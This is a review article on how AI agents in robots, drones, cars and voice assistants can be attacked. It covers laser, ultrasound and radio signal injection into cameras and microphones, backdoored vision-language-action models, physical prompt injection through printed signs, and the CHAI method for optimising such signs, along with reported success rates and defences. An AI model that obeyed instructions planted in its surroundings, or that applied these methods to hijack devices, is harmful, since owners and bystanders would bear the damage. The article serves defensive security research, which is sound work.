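# Sensor, IoT and physical-environment threats to AI agents

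## How an agent on a device senses, decides and acts, and where an attacker can enter

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in a physical place through a robot, vehicle, drone or other machine. Many such agents now use a large language model, or a model built on one, to interpret sensor data and choose the next action. Similar agents run homes and factories through the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes network-connected cameras, locks, thermostats and meters. Both kinds of agent can sense and affect their surroundings only through their devices, so someone who changes what those devices deliver, or what stands in front of them, can change what the agent does.

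### One cycle of a household robot

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot whose owner tells it to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place. The job takes many short cycles, one of which goes roughly as follows. Light from the cup enters the robot's camera, where a chip turns it into a grid of numbers. Perception software turns the grid into a world state, the agent's structured record of where things are and what condition they are in, such as one dirty cup on the counter with its handle to the left. A planner uses that record and the owner's request to work out the next steps, a controller converts the first step into motor commands, and the arm moves. The camera then takes another picture of the scene, which the arm has now changed.

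Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the same loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m is memory and any documents the agent has retrieved, and o is the raw observation. The world state is s, the model's internal reasoning is h, the plan is p, and a is the action in a form the machine can execute. The resulting states of the robot and its surroundings are r and x, from which the next observation comes. Each arrow is a trust boundary, where one part of the system relies on what another part passes to it, and an attacker can try to enter at any of them.

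Gao and colleagues point out that when the gripper closes and misses the cup, you can't tell from the miss alone whether the position estimate was out of date, the grip was unsuitable or the movement was late. An attack is another possible cause. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception.

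### Models that plan and models that move

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In a robot, it can serve as the planner. Given a picture of a kitchen and the owner's request, it outputs a step such as "pick up the cup by its handle", which separate software carries out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. Developers typically build a VLA by taking a VLM that already has broad knowledge from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

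A system can also combine a VLM with a VLA. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" systems, in which a single VLA goes from instruction to movement, with hierarchical ones, in which a VLM planner directs VLA modules. Kadam and Parsa add an intermediate design, in which a slow VLM passes internal features to a fast action module trained jointly with it. The choice matters for security because a hierarchical system produces a plan that another program can check before anything moves, whereas a flat VLA may expose neither a world state nor a plan.

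Slow inference gives an attacker another opening. According to Kadam and Parsa, VLAs often compute only a few times a second, while a robot arm needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. The usual remedy is action chunking, in which the model outputs a list of H future actions, [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁], from one observation and the robot executes them in order. If H is 25 and the robot executes 50 actions a second, half a second of movement depends on a single image, unless the system replaces the chunk early. Most VLAs also take in only the current time step, so they have no earlier image that would reveal a sudden jump in the scene.

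### Why an error in one cycle can grow in the next

Robots learn many skills by imitation. Engineers record an expert doing the task and train a policy, the function that picks the next action, to copy the recordings. The recordings contain only situations the expert encountered. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small mistake moves the robot into a situation the expert rarely visited, where the policy has few or no relevant examples and makes further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

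In a robot air hockey experiment reported in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a student network trained only on runs under its teacher's control saved 67.1% of shots. After the researchers applied one round of correction for the mismatch between those runs and the student's own, the same design with the same random seed saved 98.7%. Much of the student's weakness therefore came from situations that its own play produced and the teacher's runs had not covered.

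*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a simple model of how a robot's errors compound. The robot starts with error rate ε₀, each error raises the rate by k, and after (1 − ε₀)/k errors it goes wrong at every step. If the rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each error, then on average the first error comes after 20 steps and the tenth comes two steps after the ninth. After 19 errors, about 71 steps in, every action is wrong.

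That model leaves out real robots' ability to recover from errors. The next picture may show the gripper empty and the cup still on the counter, and the robot tries again. Feedback can therefore shrink an error as well as enlarge it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a common reason why feedback fails to shrink errors: perception software rarely passes the planner a measure of its uncertainty. The planner then treats an uncertain position estimate like a certain one, when it could have had the robot slow down or look again.

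The errors in this research arose without an attacker, but they suggest that an attacker may not have to control a whole run. If an attacker pushes the robot early on into a situation that the training data did not cover, the robot's own errors could be enough to take it further off course. A policy's score on recorded data is also weak evidence of how it behaves under attack. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes control problems in which the error over a full run is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's own data.

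### What Deng and colleagues claimed

*AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveys the security of AI agents in general, most of them software without a body, and covers the physical environment in a few paragraphs. It argues that an agent inherits the flaws of its hardware. An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in a sensor can keep information from reaching the agent in time, which effectively shuts the agent down. A weak Bluetooth module can leak data. Outdated versions and hardware from unreliable sources introduce known vulnerabilities.

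Devices collect text, sensor signals, audio and video. Deng and colleagues argue that this data is so varied and complex that attackers can "disguise harmful inputs, such as Trojans, within the information collected by hardware devices". Interference with the signals themselves can lead the agent to misread its surroundings or leave it unable to read them at all. Deng and colleagues base this point on an analogy with self-driving cars, whose many sensors face jamming and spoofing.

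A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a robot's hardware may not carry out an instruction as intended. Software can often retry after an error, but a robot that has dropped a cup cannot. Deng and colleagues also warn that a wrong action may do real and irreversible harm.

As remedies, they propose reliable hardware, up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware), and security checks on incoming data, with anything that contains a threat removed quickly. They report no experiments on any of these points, so the passage offers only hypotheses. In a comparison of earlier surveys, Feng and colleagues mark the 2025 version as not covering the physical layer. That seems a little harsh, since their scale has a grade for brief discussion, but the version does lack depth on the topic.

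The remedies are also uneven. Firmware updates close known holes, but "check the incoming data" leaves open what to check for and how fast. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from the power grid: a protection relay that works on a 4-millisecond cycle cannot wait for a deepfake detector that must first collect 15 to 20 seconds of signal. Such a detector can still vet an operator's recorded command outside the control loop. Deng and colleagues offer no specific remedy for irreversible harm.

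### Three meanings of "Trojan"

Deng and colleagues do not define "Trojan", and in this field the word can mean three quite different things.

Their sentence most naturally describes a trojaned input, which is ordinary-looking device data that conceals harmful content. For example, a doorbell camera might deliver a picture with a hidden instruction. The harm comes from the picture, even though the camera works and nobody has tampered with the model.

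A backdoored model is one that someone has altered before use so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In the attack Feng and colleagues sketch, an attacker adds a poisoned recording to the training data, training writes the backdoor into the VLA's weights, and much later a particular scene triggers it. Ordinary testing offers poor protection because a well-designed backdoor leaves normal performance intact.

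In the oldest sense, a Trojan is malicious software on a device, such as a camera app or firmware update with hidden functions. It can change pictures after the camera takes them or bypass the AI model altogether, so it does not have to fool the model. In another of Feng and colleagues' sketches, a program without credentials joins the messaging system that links a robot's parts, then sends a false speed setting that pushes the motors beyond their safe range.

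The right repair depends on this distinction. Installing clean firmware removes malicious software from the camera but does not fix a backdoored model. Replacing the model with a clean one removes the backdoor, but the new model may still follow an instruction hidden in a later picture. A backdoor can look like a trojaned input from outside, since its trigger may also arrive through the camera. One way to tell them apart is to show the same picture to a clean copy of the model, which should have no special response to a backdoor trigger.

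The hidden instruction in the doorbell picture is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in material it reads, although its user never gave them. Physical prompt injection delivers such instructions through text or speech in the agent's surroundings. Neither kind requires the instructions to be hidden, and even a sign in large print can work.

### The first compromised trust boundary

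Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first compromised trust boundary, which is the earliest point at which the attacker acts directly on something the system relies on and makes it untrustworthy. They count later failures as propagation. They classify attacks this way because names such as "backdoor" and "prompt injection" describe a method without identifying where the attacker got in. The final damage does not identify the entry point either, since very different attacks can have the same result, such as a broken cup.

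They record each attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is that first boundary, M the method, P the path through later parts of the system, and E the final effect. To find B₀, an analyst goes through twelve questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes. The first three cover harm that the attacker wrote into training data or a model component, harm that came through the channel where the user gives tasks, and harm that came through memory, retrieved documents or tool output. The next three cover real content in the scene that the sensor read correctly, a raw sensor signal that the attacker altered, and a world state that the attacker altered. The last six cover reasoning, plans, action commands, networks, other robots and motors. For a backdoor, the analyst stops at the first question, even if the trigger is something the camera sees.

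Three of these entry points are easy to confuse. Suppose the robot has washed the cup and its owner has told it to put the cup on the shelf, but the cup ends up in the waste bin.

A visitor leaves a printed card on a kitchen shelf saying that cups go in the bin, and a robot reads it correctly and obeys it. The fault is that the robot treats text in the scene as an order from its owner. Better vision would not prevent this. A filter for malicious text would not either, because the sentence is harmless in itself and the owner might have written it. The robot needs a record of where each piece of information came from and a rule about what each source may change. Under that rule, text read through the camera can inform the robot about the kitchen but cannot change its task.

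**A corrupted sensor signal.** In signal injection, an attacker sends light, sound or radio energy into a sensor so that it reports something that is not there. For example, someone shines light into the robot's camera so that the shelf's edge appears too far to the left, above the bin, and the arm lets go there. Rules about which sources have authority don't help, because the false picture comes from the robot's own camera, which it has every reason to use. The defence has to be in perception, using either a camera and model that withstand the disturbance or a second sensor that the light does not affect.

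**An attacker can forge the agent's stored world state after the sensors have captured the scene accurately.** If the perception software correctly locates a shelf and a bin, but someone with access to the stored record then swaps their positions, the planner will follow the owner's request and still send a cup to the wrong place. Filtering instructions doesn't help because the attacker adds none, and a better camera doesn't help because the forgery happens after the picture is taken. A program that checks plans for safety will also approve this plan if it consults the same record. Protection therefore requires checking who or what wrote each entry, when, and whether the entry agrees with fresh sensor data and with its value a moment earlier.

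The rule is harder to apply to some systems than to this kitchen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, especially for VLAs that fuse perception, reasoning and action in one network. Categories can overlap in other systems too. An intruder who uses the home network to swap the shelf and the bin fits both the question about world state and the later one about networks. The fixed order assigns the attack to the world state, but the owner would also want to secure the network. A defender can start at the first boundary and use the path P to find where else the attack could have failed.

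### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. For a robot, this rate depends heavily on which outcome researchers count. Liu and colleagues ask for two rates, one for trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal and one for trials in which the final physical state does. If the planner decides on the bin in 80 trials out of 100 and the cup lands there in 50, the rates are 80% and 50%. In the 30 trials where the planner chose the bin but the cup did not land there, the arm may have been unable to reach, or a collision check may have stopped it. Liu and colleagues argue that studies that count only a model's agreement to a harmful request overstate the physical danger, because many such attacks fail at these later stages.

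The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its assigned task. It can fall to zero even when the attacker doesn't get the intended result. If an attacker wants the robot to put cups in the bin, but the attack makes it drop every cup instead, both the task success rate and the attack success rate are zero. Evaluating a defence also requires both rates, because a robot that refuses every job has an attack success rate near zero but completes no tasks.

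## Laser, sound and radio signals aimed at a robot's cameras and microphones

The example of a cup landing in the bin because someone shone light into the robot's camera was invented. In *Phantom Menace*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested eight sensor attacks on four VLAs, first in simulation and then on a real robot arm. Six of the attacks target cameras and two target microphones.

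All eight attacks come from older research on sensor security. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, counts sensor spoofing among the threats that robots run by large models inherit from earlier robots. An injected signal disappears as soon as the attacker switches it off, unlike an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a vision model err. The physics of each attack determines its range, which devices it affects and what kind of fix can work.

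### How ultrasound becomes a spoken command

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, and voice devices have no use for it, so a low-pass filter behind the microphone removes it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got spoken commands past that filter. They played an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, whose strength rose and fell with the waveform of the command. The trick relies on a small imperfection in microphones. The output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound, but also contains a term proportional to its square. With m(t) for the command and f for the carrier's frequency, the derivation takes three lines:

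s_in = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft), and s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²

B·s_in² = (B/2)(1 + m(t))² (1 + cos(4πft))

after the filter: B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)²

A and B are constants of the microphone, and the second line uses the identity cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2. The filter removes everything near the frequencies f and 2f, including the whole A term. It leaves a constant, the command and a distorted copy of the command. The distortion is small if m is small. For example, where m(t) is 0.2, the distorted copy is a tenth the size of the command. A sharper filter in the same place would not help, because the squaring happens before the filter and has already shifted the command to ordinary speech frequencies.

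Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices running seven speech recognition systems. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The attack's maximum range varied from 2 cm to 175 cm, depending on the device and on whether the attack also had to wake the assistant. Assistants trained to respond to their owner's voice were harder to wake, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke a copy of Siri that had learned a different synthetic voice.

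More power extends the range only up to a point, because loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones, and a loudspeaker driven hard enough starts to play the hidden command aloud. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an array of ultrasonic speakers that reached 7.6 m, and notes that several ultrasonic sources playing together can produce audible by-products that reveal an attack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, send the ultrasound through solid material instead of air, so the attacker needs no clear line to the device.

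### Light that a microphone records as sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the beam's brightness to match the waveform of a voice command. The microphone's output followed the changes in brightness as if they were sound.

The microphones in phones and smart speakers usually contain a thin membrane, which flexes with air pressure, and a small chip, which turns the flexing into a voltage. When the researchers opened a microphone and lit each part separately, the chip gave the stronger signal. Light produces a current in a semiconductor, and the chip's circuit passes that current on like a signal from the membrane. After the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light on the chip had no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate slightly.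 Some manufacturers already cover the chip with opaque resin, which should prevent the stronger effect but probably leaves the membrane exposed.

The team tested 17 voice-controlled products and got commands into all of them at close range, counting a success only when a product recognised each command three times in a row. Some products needed more than a hundred times as much light as others. Two smart speakers still responded at 110 m, the length of the longest corridor the team could safely use, and the method also worked through closed windows and between buildings. It needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so it is much harder to use against a speaker that isn't visible from outside.

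### Stripes, broken frames and blur

Most cheap cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another. If a light flashes while the camera is reading a frame, only the rows exposed at that moment receive the extra light, and a bright stripe appears across the image. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the same flash would brighten the whole frame.

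Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, worked out how the stripes depend on timing. If the light flashes f times a second and the camera takes F frames a second, each frame contains f/F stripes. For example, a light that flashes 90 times a second puts three stripes into each frame of a camera that takes 30 frames a second. If f is not a whole multiple of F, the stripes drift from one frame to the next. Longer exposures make the stripes wider because each row's exposure overlaps with its neighbours'.

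Köhler and colleagues produced the effect on seven cameras. In tests that partly simulated the stripes on existing video, the most effective attack settings hid up to 75% of the objects that detection software had found. The attacker cannot see the camera's picture, so the stripes fall in random places and cannot target a particular object. Standard measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack, but a small addition to the object detector's neural network did.

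Other work aims for more control. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) tries to make a model give a particular wrong label by manipulating a light source that flickers too fast for people to notice. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to road signs and explains that drift is a problem for the attacker because the car's reading of the sign keeps changing as the stripes move across it.

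Radio interference corrupts the picture on its way from the sensor to the processor. Each point on a colour sensor records only one colour, and the colours alternate in a fixed pattern from row to row. Lu and colleagues explain that the receiver discards rows that arrive with errors. When a row is missing, the rows after it no longer match the expected pattern, so the processor gives them the wrong colours, which show up as purple strips. Interference can also corrupt the memory addresses that mark where a frame begins and ends. The camera then joins parts of different frames into one picture, an effect called truncation.

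The last camera attack, described by Ji, Cheng and colleagues in *Poltergeist*, a 2021 paper on driverless cars, uses sound. Many cameras contain motion sensors that detect shaking, and a stabiliser that shifts the lens or the image to compensate. The sensors track the movement of a tiny mass. Sound at the right pitch makes that mass resonate, so the sensors register movement when the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false movement, which blurs the picture. In the paper's model, the length of a straight smear is proportional to the false acceleration and to the square of the exposure time, so a dim scene that needs a long exposure should blur more.

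Ji and colleagues first tested the effect of such blur by adding it to road photographs with image-editing software. A detector that had recognised a car with 99.7% confidence missed it after moderate horizontal blur was added. In another photograph, a car under heavy rotational blur was classified as a person with 96.9% confidence. Blur also caused false detections of objects on empty road.

The stabiliser's range of movement limits the attack. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) puts this limit at about 1–3% of the image's width for stabilisers that shift the lens, or 6 to 19 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. The blur differs from ordinary soft focus because a vibrating part slows down at each end of its swing, so the camera gathers most of its light near those two positions.

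### Eight attacks on four models

Lu and colleagues used all of these effects. Three of their camera attacks use light: blinding the camera with a laser, projecting a false image into the scene or onto the lens, and drawing coloured stripes with a flickering laser. Two use radio interference to produce either colour strips or truncated frames, and one uses ultrasound to blur the picture. The two microphone attacks are voice denial of service, which drowns out the owner's instruction with inaudible noise, and voice spoofing, which adds a false instruction to the owner's.

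The researchers recorded some of the effects on real cameras and reproduced others from published descriptions. They applied the effects at weak, medium and strong intensity to the images that a VLA receives in LIBERO, a simulator of robot manipulation tasks. LIBERO has four groups of tasks. "Spatial" tasks vary the arrangement of the same objects, "object" tasks vary the objects, "goal" tasks keep the scene and vary the instruction, and "long" tasks have many steps.

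OpenVLA was the weakest of the four models to begin with. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, takes in images from several cameras and the arm's state, and has an extra component that lets the instruction influence how it processes the images. The other two, π0 and π0-fast, also use more than one camera.

OpenVLA completed 84.7% of the spatial tasks without an attack and none under strong laser blinding. Under strong ultrasound blur, it completed no tasks in any of the four groups, and under weak blur it completed only 3.4% of the spatial tasks. The other three models did far better, and under strong laser blinding OpenVLA-OFT still completed 87.8% of the spatial tasks, π0-fast 62% and π0 57%. Lu and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to the extra cameras. That seems plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and no experiment removed a camera to check.

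Success rates fell more on long tasks. Strong laser stripes lowered π0's success rate by only about three percentage points on the spatial tasks, but cut it from 85.2% to 40.4% on the long ones. Compounding error would produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues, in the survey that sorts attacks by trust boundary, warn that compounding error can amplify the effect of a disturbed image on a VLA.

Lu and colleagues simulated the voice attacks without modeling the acoustics. For denial of service, they replaced the instruction with the word "None". For spoofing, they added a sentence telling the robot to disregard its order and stay still. The scores therefore measure how a VLA behaves after a fully successful injection, not how often an injection would succeed.

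Spoofing hurt OpenVLA-OFT far more than π0. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.6% to 7% on the spatial tasks and to zero on the other three groups. π0 kept 91.6% on the spatial tasks, although it dropped from 95.8% to 56.7% on the goal tasks. Lu and colleagues offer two reasons. The more convincing one is that OpenVLA-OFT has a component designed to make it follow instructions closely, which would make it follow the attacker's instruction closely as well. The other is that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are built on large language models, but this explains little, since *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a standard part of modern VLAs.

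The denial-of-service results raise a doubt about what the benchmark measures. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the object tasks, where each scene goes with one instruction and the model could work out what to do from the picture. It completed only 10.2% of the goal tasks, where the scene does not show which instruction applies. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which actions belong to which scene. If so, some of the resistance to camera attacks comes from familiarity with the test, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have that resistance.

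### Where the simulator and the real arm disagree

For the physical trials, the researchers used a Franka arm with a microphone and two cameras, one facing the table and one on the wrist. They retrained each model on an hour of recordings of people controlling the arm remotely, then had it pick up and place a block. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack, using settings chosen in the simulator.

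The attacks caused the robot arm to drop objects, hit its surroundings, grasp the wrong object or move erratically. Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment between physical and simulation conclusions". For two of the models, the table compares results on the simulated spatial tasks with results from the real trials. The simulated camera attacks are at strong intensity.

| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
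|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 8 of 10 | 96.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 87.8% | 0 of 10 | 57.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 98.4% | 1 of 10 | 97.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 95.4% | 0 of 10 | 94.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Radio colour strips | 98.2% | 0 of 10 | 97.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Radio truncation | 96.4% | 0 of 10 | 95.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 90.8% | 0 of 10 | 82.0% | 1 of 10 |
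| Voice denial of service | 61.2% | 7 of 10 | 27.6% | 0 of 10 |
| Voice spoofing | 7.0% | 0 of 10 | 91.6% | 9 of 10 |

The voice-spoofing results support the claim well. The attack severely degraded OpenVLA-OFT's performance and barely affected π0, both in the simulator and on the arm. The camera-attack results support the claim only loosely, in that the attacks did harm in both settings. The clearest mismatch is light projection, which had no measurable effect on π0 in the simulated spatial tasks, while on the arm π0 succeeded in one of ten attempts.

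Chance can't explain a gap this large, even with only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, far below 98%. Smaller differences are less reliable. OpenVLA's drop from 5 successes in 10 without an attack to 3 in 10 under voice spoofing could easily be luck.

Light projection is not an isolated case. Across all six camera attacks and all four models, the real arm succeeded in 12 of 240 trials. π0 accounted for 11 of those successes, in 60 trials (about 18%), compared with its average of about 75% over the four simulated task groups at strong intensity.

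The real attacks were more effective than the simulated ones, which is surprising. Liu and colleagues point out that a physical attack has to survive changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, the robot's own movement and the camera's automatic exposure, all of which should make it less reliable than a simulated one. One possible explanation is that the models were trained on so little data, an hour of recordings, that any unfamiliar picture would confuse them. The simulation may also understate the attack's effect, because it adds the attacker's light to an otherwise intact image. A real camera, as Köhler and colleagues note, reacts to bright light by shortening its exposure, and the rest of the scene goes dark. The conference paper doesn't report whether each attack reached one of the arm's cameras or both, or whether those cameras have the stabiliser that the ultrasound attack requires.

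The published results cannot separate these explanations, but adding the simulated overlay to the real arm's camera feed could. If the arm still placed the block, the overlay would be the explanation, and if it failed, the retrained models would be. Until someone runs this test, a VLA's good score under simulated signal injection is weak evidence that it would withstand a real attack, although a bad score is still a useful warning.

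The trials also don't show how much control an attacker gains. Lu and colleagues report only task success rates, not how often the arm stood still, dropped the block or hit the table. Even the spoofed instruction was only a command not to move. The experiments show that an outsider can stop a robot from doing its job and sometimes make it do damage, but not that the outsider can direct its movements, such as where it puts a cup.

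### Training on attacked pictures

As a defence, Lu and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of the attacks it should withstand. They trained each VLA first on clean data, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of the six camera attacks at a random intensity.

The paper reports a loss of about 3% of performance on clean tasks, which fits its results for OpenVLA. Averaged over all four models and task groups, its results give a loss of about 1.4 percentage points, but π0 fell much further on long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%.

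The benefit of the training varied widely by attack. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success rate on the object tasks rose from zero to 66.6%, and under medium laser stripes it rose from 34% to 85.2%. Under truncated frames, it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4% on the object tasks and stayed at zero on the long ones. The training also helped little against light projection, where success rose from 59.4% to 66.2% on the spatial tasks but fell from 14% to 11.8% on the long ones, so the paper's statement that performance improved "across the board" is not quite right.

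The difference is probably because blur and stripes leave most of the scene visible, so a model can learn to find objects in it, while truncation can remove an object from the image altogether, which training cannot fix. A second camera can still capture the missing object. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses more than one view, went from 45% to 79.8% on long tasks under truncation after the same training.

Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to disturbances outside the training data, but the training included the same six attacks used in the test. They tested the defended models only at medium intensity and only in the simulator. The tests did not cover other kinds of attack, an attacker who knows about the defence or, most importantly given the gap above, the real arm. Li and colleagues list defences that work under physical conditions among the field's open problems.

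### Hidden commands to current voice assistants

The training covered only cameras, so it doesn't protect the microphone. In the Franka experiments, a speech recogniser turned the microphone's signal into text before the VLA received it. The text doesn't show who spoke or whether people in the room could have heard the sound. Research from 2026 suggests that the old ultrasonic attack still works on newer assistants, which process sound directly without a separate transcript.

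In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 audio models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-audio. Their attacker plays a hidden command, worded like a system notice, while the user is talking to the assistant. In a sandbox with simulated tools, the DolphinAttack method had an average success rate of 81.55%, and the models completed only 11.55% of the users' own requests, down from 75.95%.

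Those figures come from computer-generated audio, so a test on a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent gives a better idea of what happens in a room. In that test, inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few of the 20 volunteers noticed anything. In one demonstration, the phone sent its user's live location to the attacker. Success also depended on the angle of the sound, falling from 69% with the source directly in front of the microphone to 28% at a right angle, averaged over all the methods tested.

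Models that understand speech better seem easier to attack. Across ten attack methods, most of them audible but hard to understand, the average success rate was 69.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 26.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without an attack, the smaller Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so part of its resistance was probably due to poor comprehension.

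In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed two limits of the older method, which needed special loudspeakers and could carry only short commands. They used sound near the upper edge of human hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, and corrected in advance for distortion from the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone, so that long instructions arrived intact. They aimed to make chatbots answer requests that the chatbots should refuse, so their scores don't measure control over a device. Still, the attack's success barely changed between 1 m and 4 m, and 32 listeners did no better than chance at telling a recording with the hidden signal from one without it.

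Their work also undermines the obvious defence of searching recordings for traces of the original high-pitched signal. Two of the three recording devices they examined filtered out those frequencies before the recording reached any software, leaving the demodulated command but no evidence of its origin. Instead of detecting ultrasonic commands, *SUAD* plays an inaudible jamming signal designed to break them up while leaving normal speech alone.

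The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* looks for a second voice in the recording instead. Software separates the recording into two tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the weaker track. It blocks the request only if that track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words. This cut DolphinAttack's success rate from 81.55% to 33.95%, and another high-frequency method's from 70.55% to 2.32%. An attacker who replays or clones the user's voice could evade the voice comparison.

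The defence also raises false alarms when other people are talking nearby. It wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary requests in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room, compared with at most 1.5% in street, station, bus and park noise. The researchers suggest that the assistant could ask the user to confirm a doubtful command, but acknowledge that frequent questions would make it less convenient to use.

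## Printed signs that robots, drones and cars obey as commands

The card that sent cups to the kitchen bin was an invented example of physical prompt injection. A sign can also mislead a robot by making a false statement about the place instead of giving an order. Researchers have tested real signs with a small car and in photographs of a robot arm's table, and simulated signs with drones and household robots.

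The method grew out of typographic attacks, in which text added to a picture makes a model misidentify what the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of these attacks on household robots, cites a measurement of 99 vision-language models (VLMs) in which added text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. A wrong label can make a robot pick up the wrong object. If the robot uses a VLM to plan its actions, text in the picture can also supply the next step of the plan.

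### What the CHAI attacker can do

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", aims to design such signs systematically. It assumes an attacker who can only place text where the vehicle's camera will see it, and who cannot touch the vehicle, break into its software or alter the camera's output. The attacker could, for example, put a message on a rooftop they own, or show it on a screen and delete it afterwards.

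The attacker cannot access the model's weights but can query the same model in advance. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. This knowledge is the most demanding assumption, though Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation.

One of their tests on CloudTrack, a drone system that looks for an object matching a written description, shows how useful that knowledge is. When the description was of a Santa Cruz police patrol car, the system rejected an unmarked police car because it detected nothing that tied the car to Santa Cruz, but it accepted a black civilian car with the department's name on it.

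The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so CHAI looks for a single sign that works across many views. An earlier method, SceneTAP, designs text for one particular picture. When Burbano and colleagues fitted signs to individual pictures of a drone landing, the signs succeeded against GPT-4o 84.35% of the time on those pictures but only 48.44% on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures succeeded 72.75% of the time on those pictures and 71.38% on new ones.

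### The search for wording and colours

In symbols, the attacker looks for the sign π that achieves

max over π of Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ], with π = (v, θ)

Here v is the wording of the sign and θ its appearance. The Iᵢ are sample pictures of the scene, g pastes the sign into a picture, and f is the model's answer given its instructions p. The answer the attacker wants for picture i is yᵢ. The bracket counts 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the best sign is the one that gets the wanted answer in the most pictures. The pasting step is

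g(I; π) = (1 − m) ⊙ I + m ⊙ a

where a is the artwork of the sign, m is 1 inside the sign and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The rest of the picture therefore stays as it was.

Trying every phrase in every colour would take too many queries, so the search has two stages. In the first stage, another language model proposes short commands. A program pastes each command into the sample pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and sends the target model's answers back to the proposing model, which then proposes more. This produces a list of about ten phrases.

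The second stage searches over phrases and colours together, using the cross-entropy method. It starts with a broad probability distribution over phrase and colour combinations, tests a random sample, and shifts probability towards the combinations that scored best. After several rounds, most new samples come from the most successful region. The formula could also cover fonts, positions and angles, but Burbano and colleagues limited the search to wording and colours to save queries.

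A sign's colours can determine whether a system obeys it. DriveLM is a driving system that queries a vision-language model (VLM) about images from six cameras. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, it correctly stopped despite a sign with a command to go on. It drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word.

### Landings, patrol cars and a small real car

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with public weights. The table shows the share of pictures for which each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. None of these pictures was used to design the signs.

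| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing (simulated pictures) | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| CloudTrack (simulated pictures) | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| DriveLM (road photographs) | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
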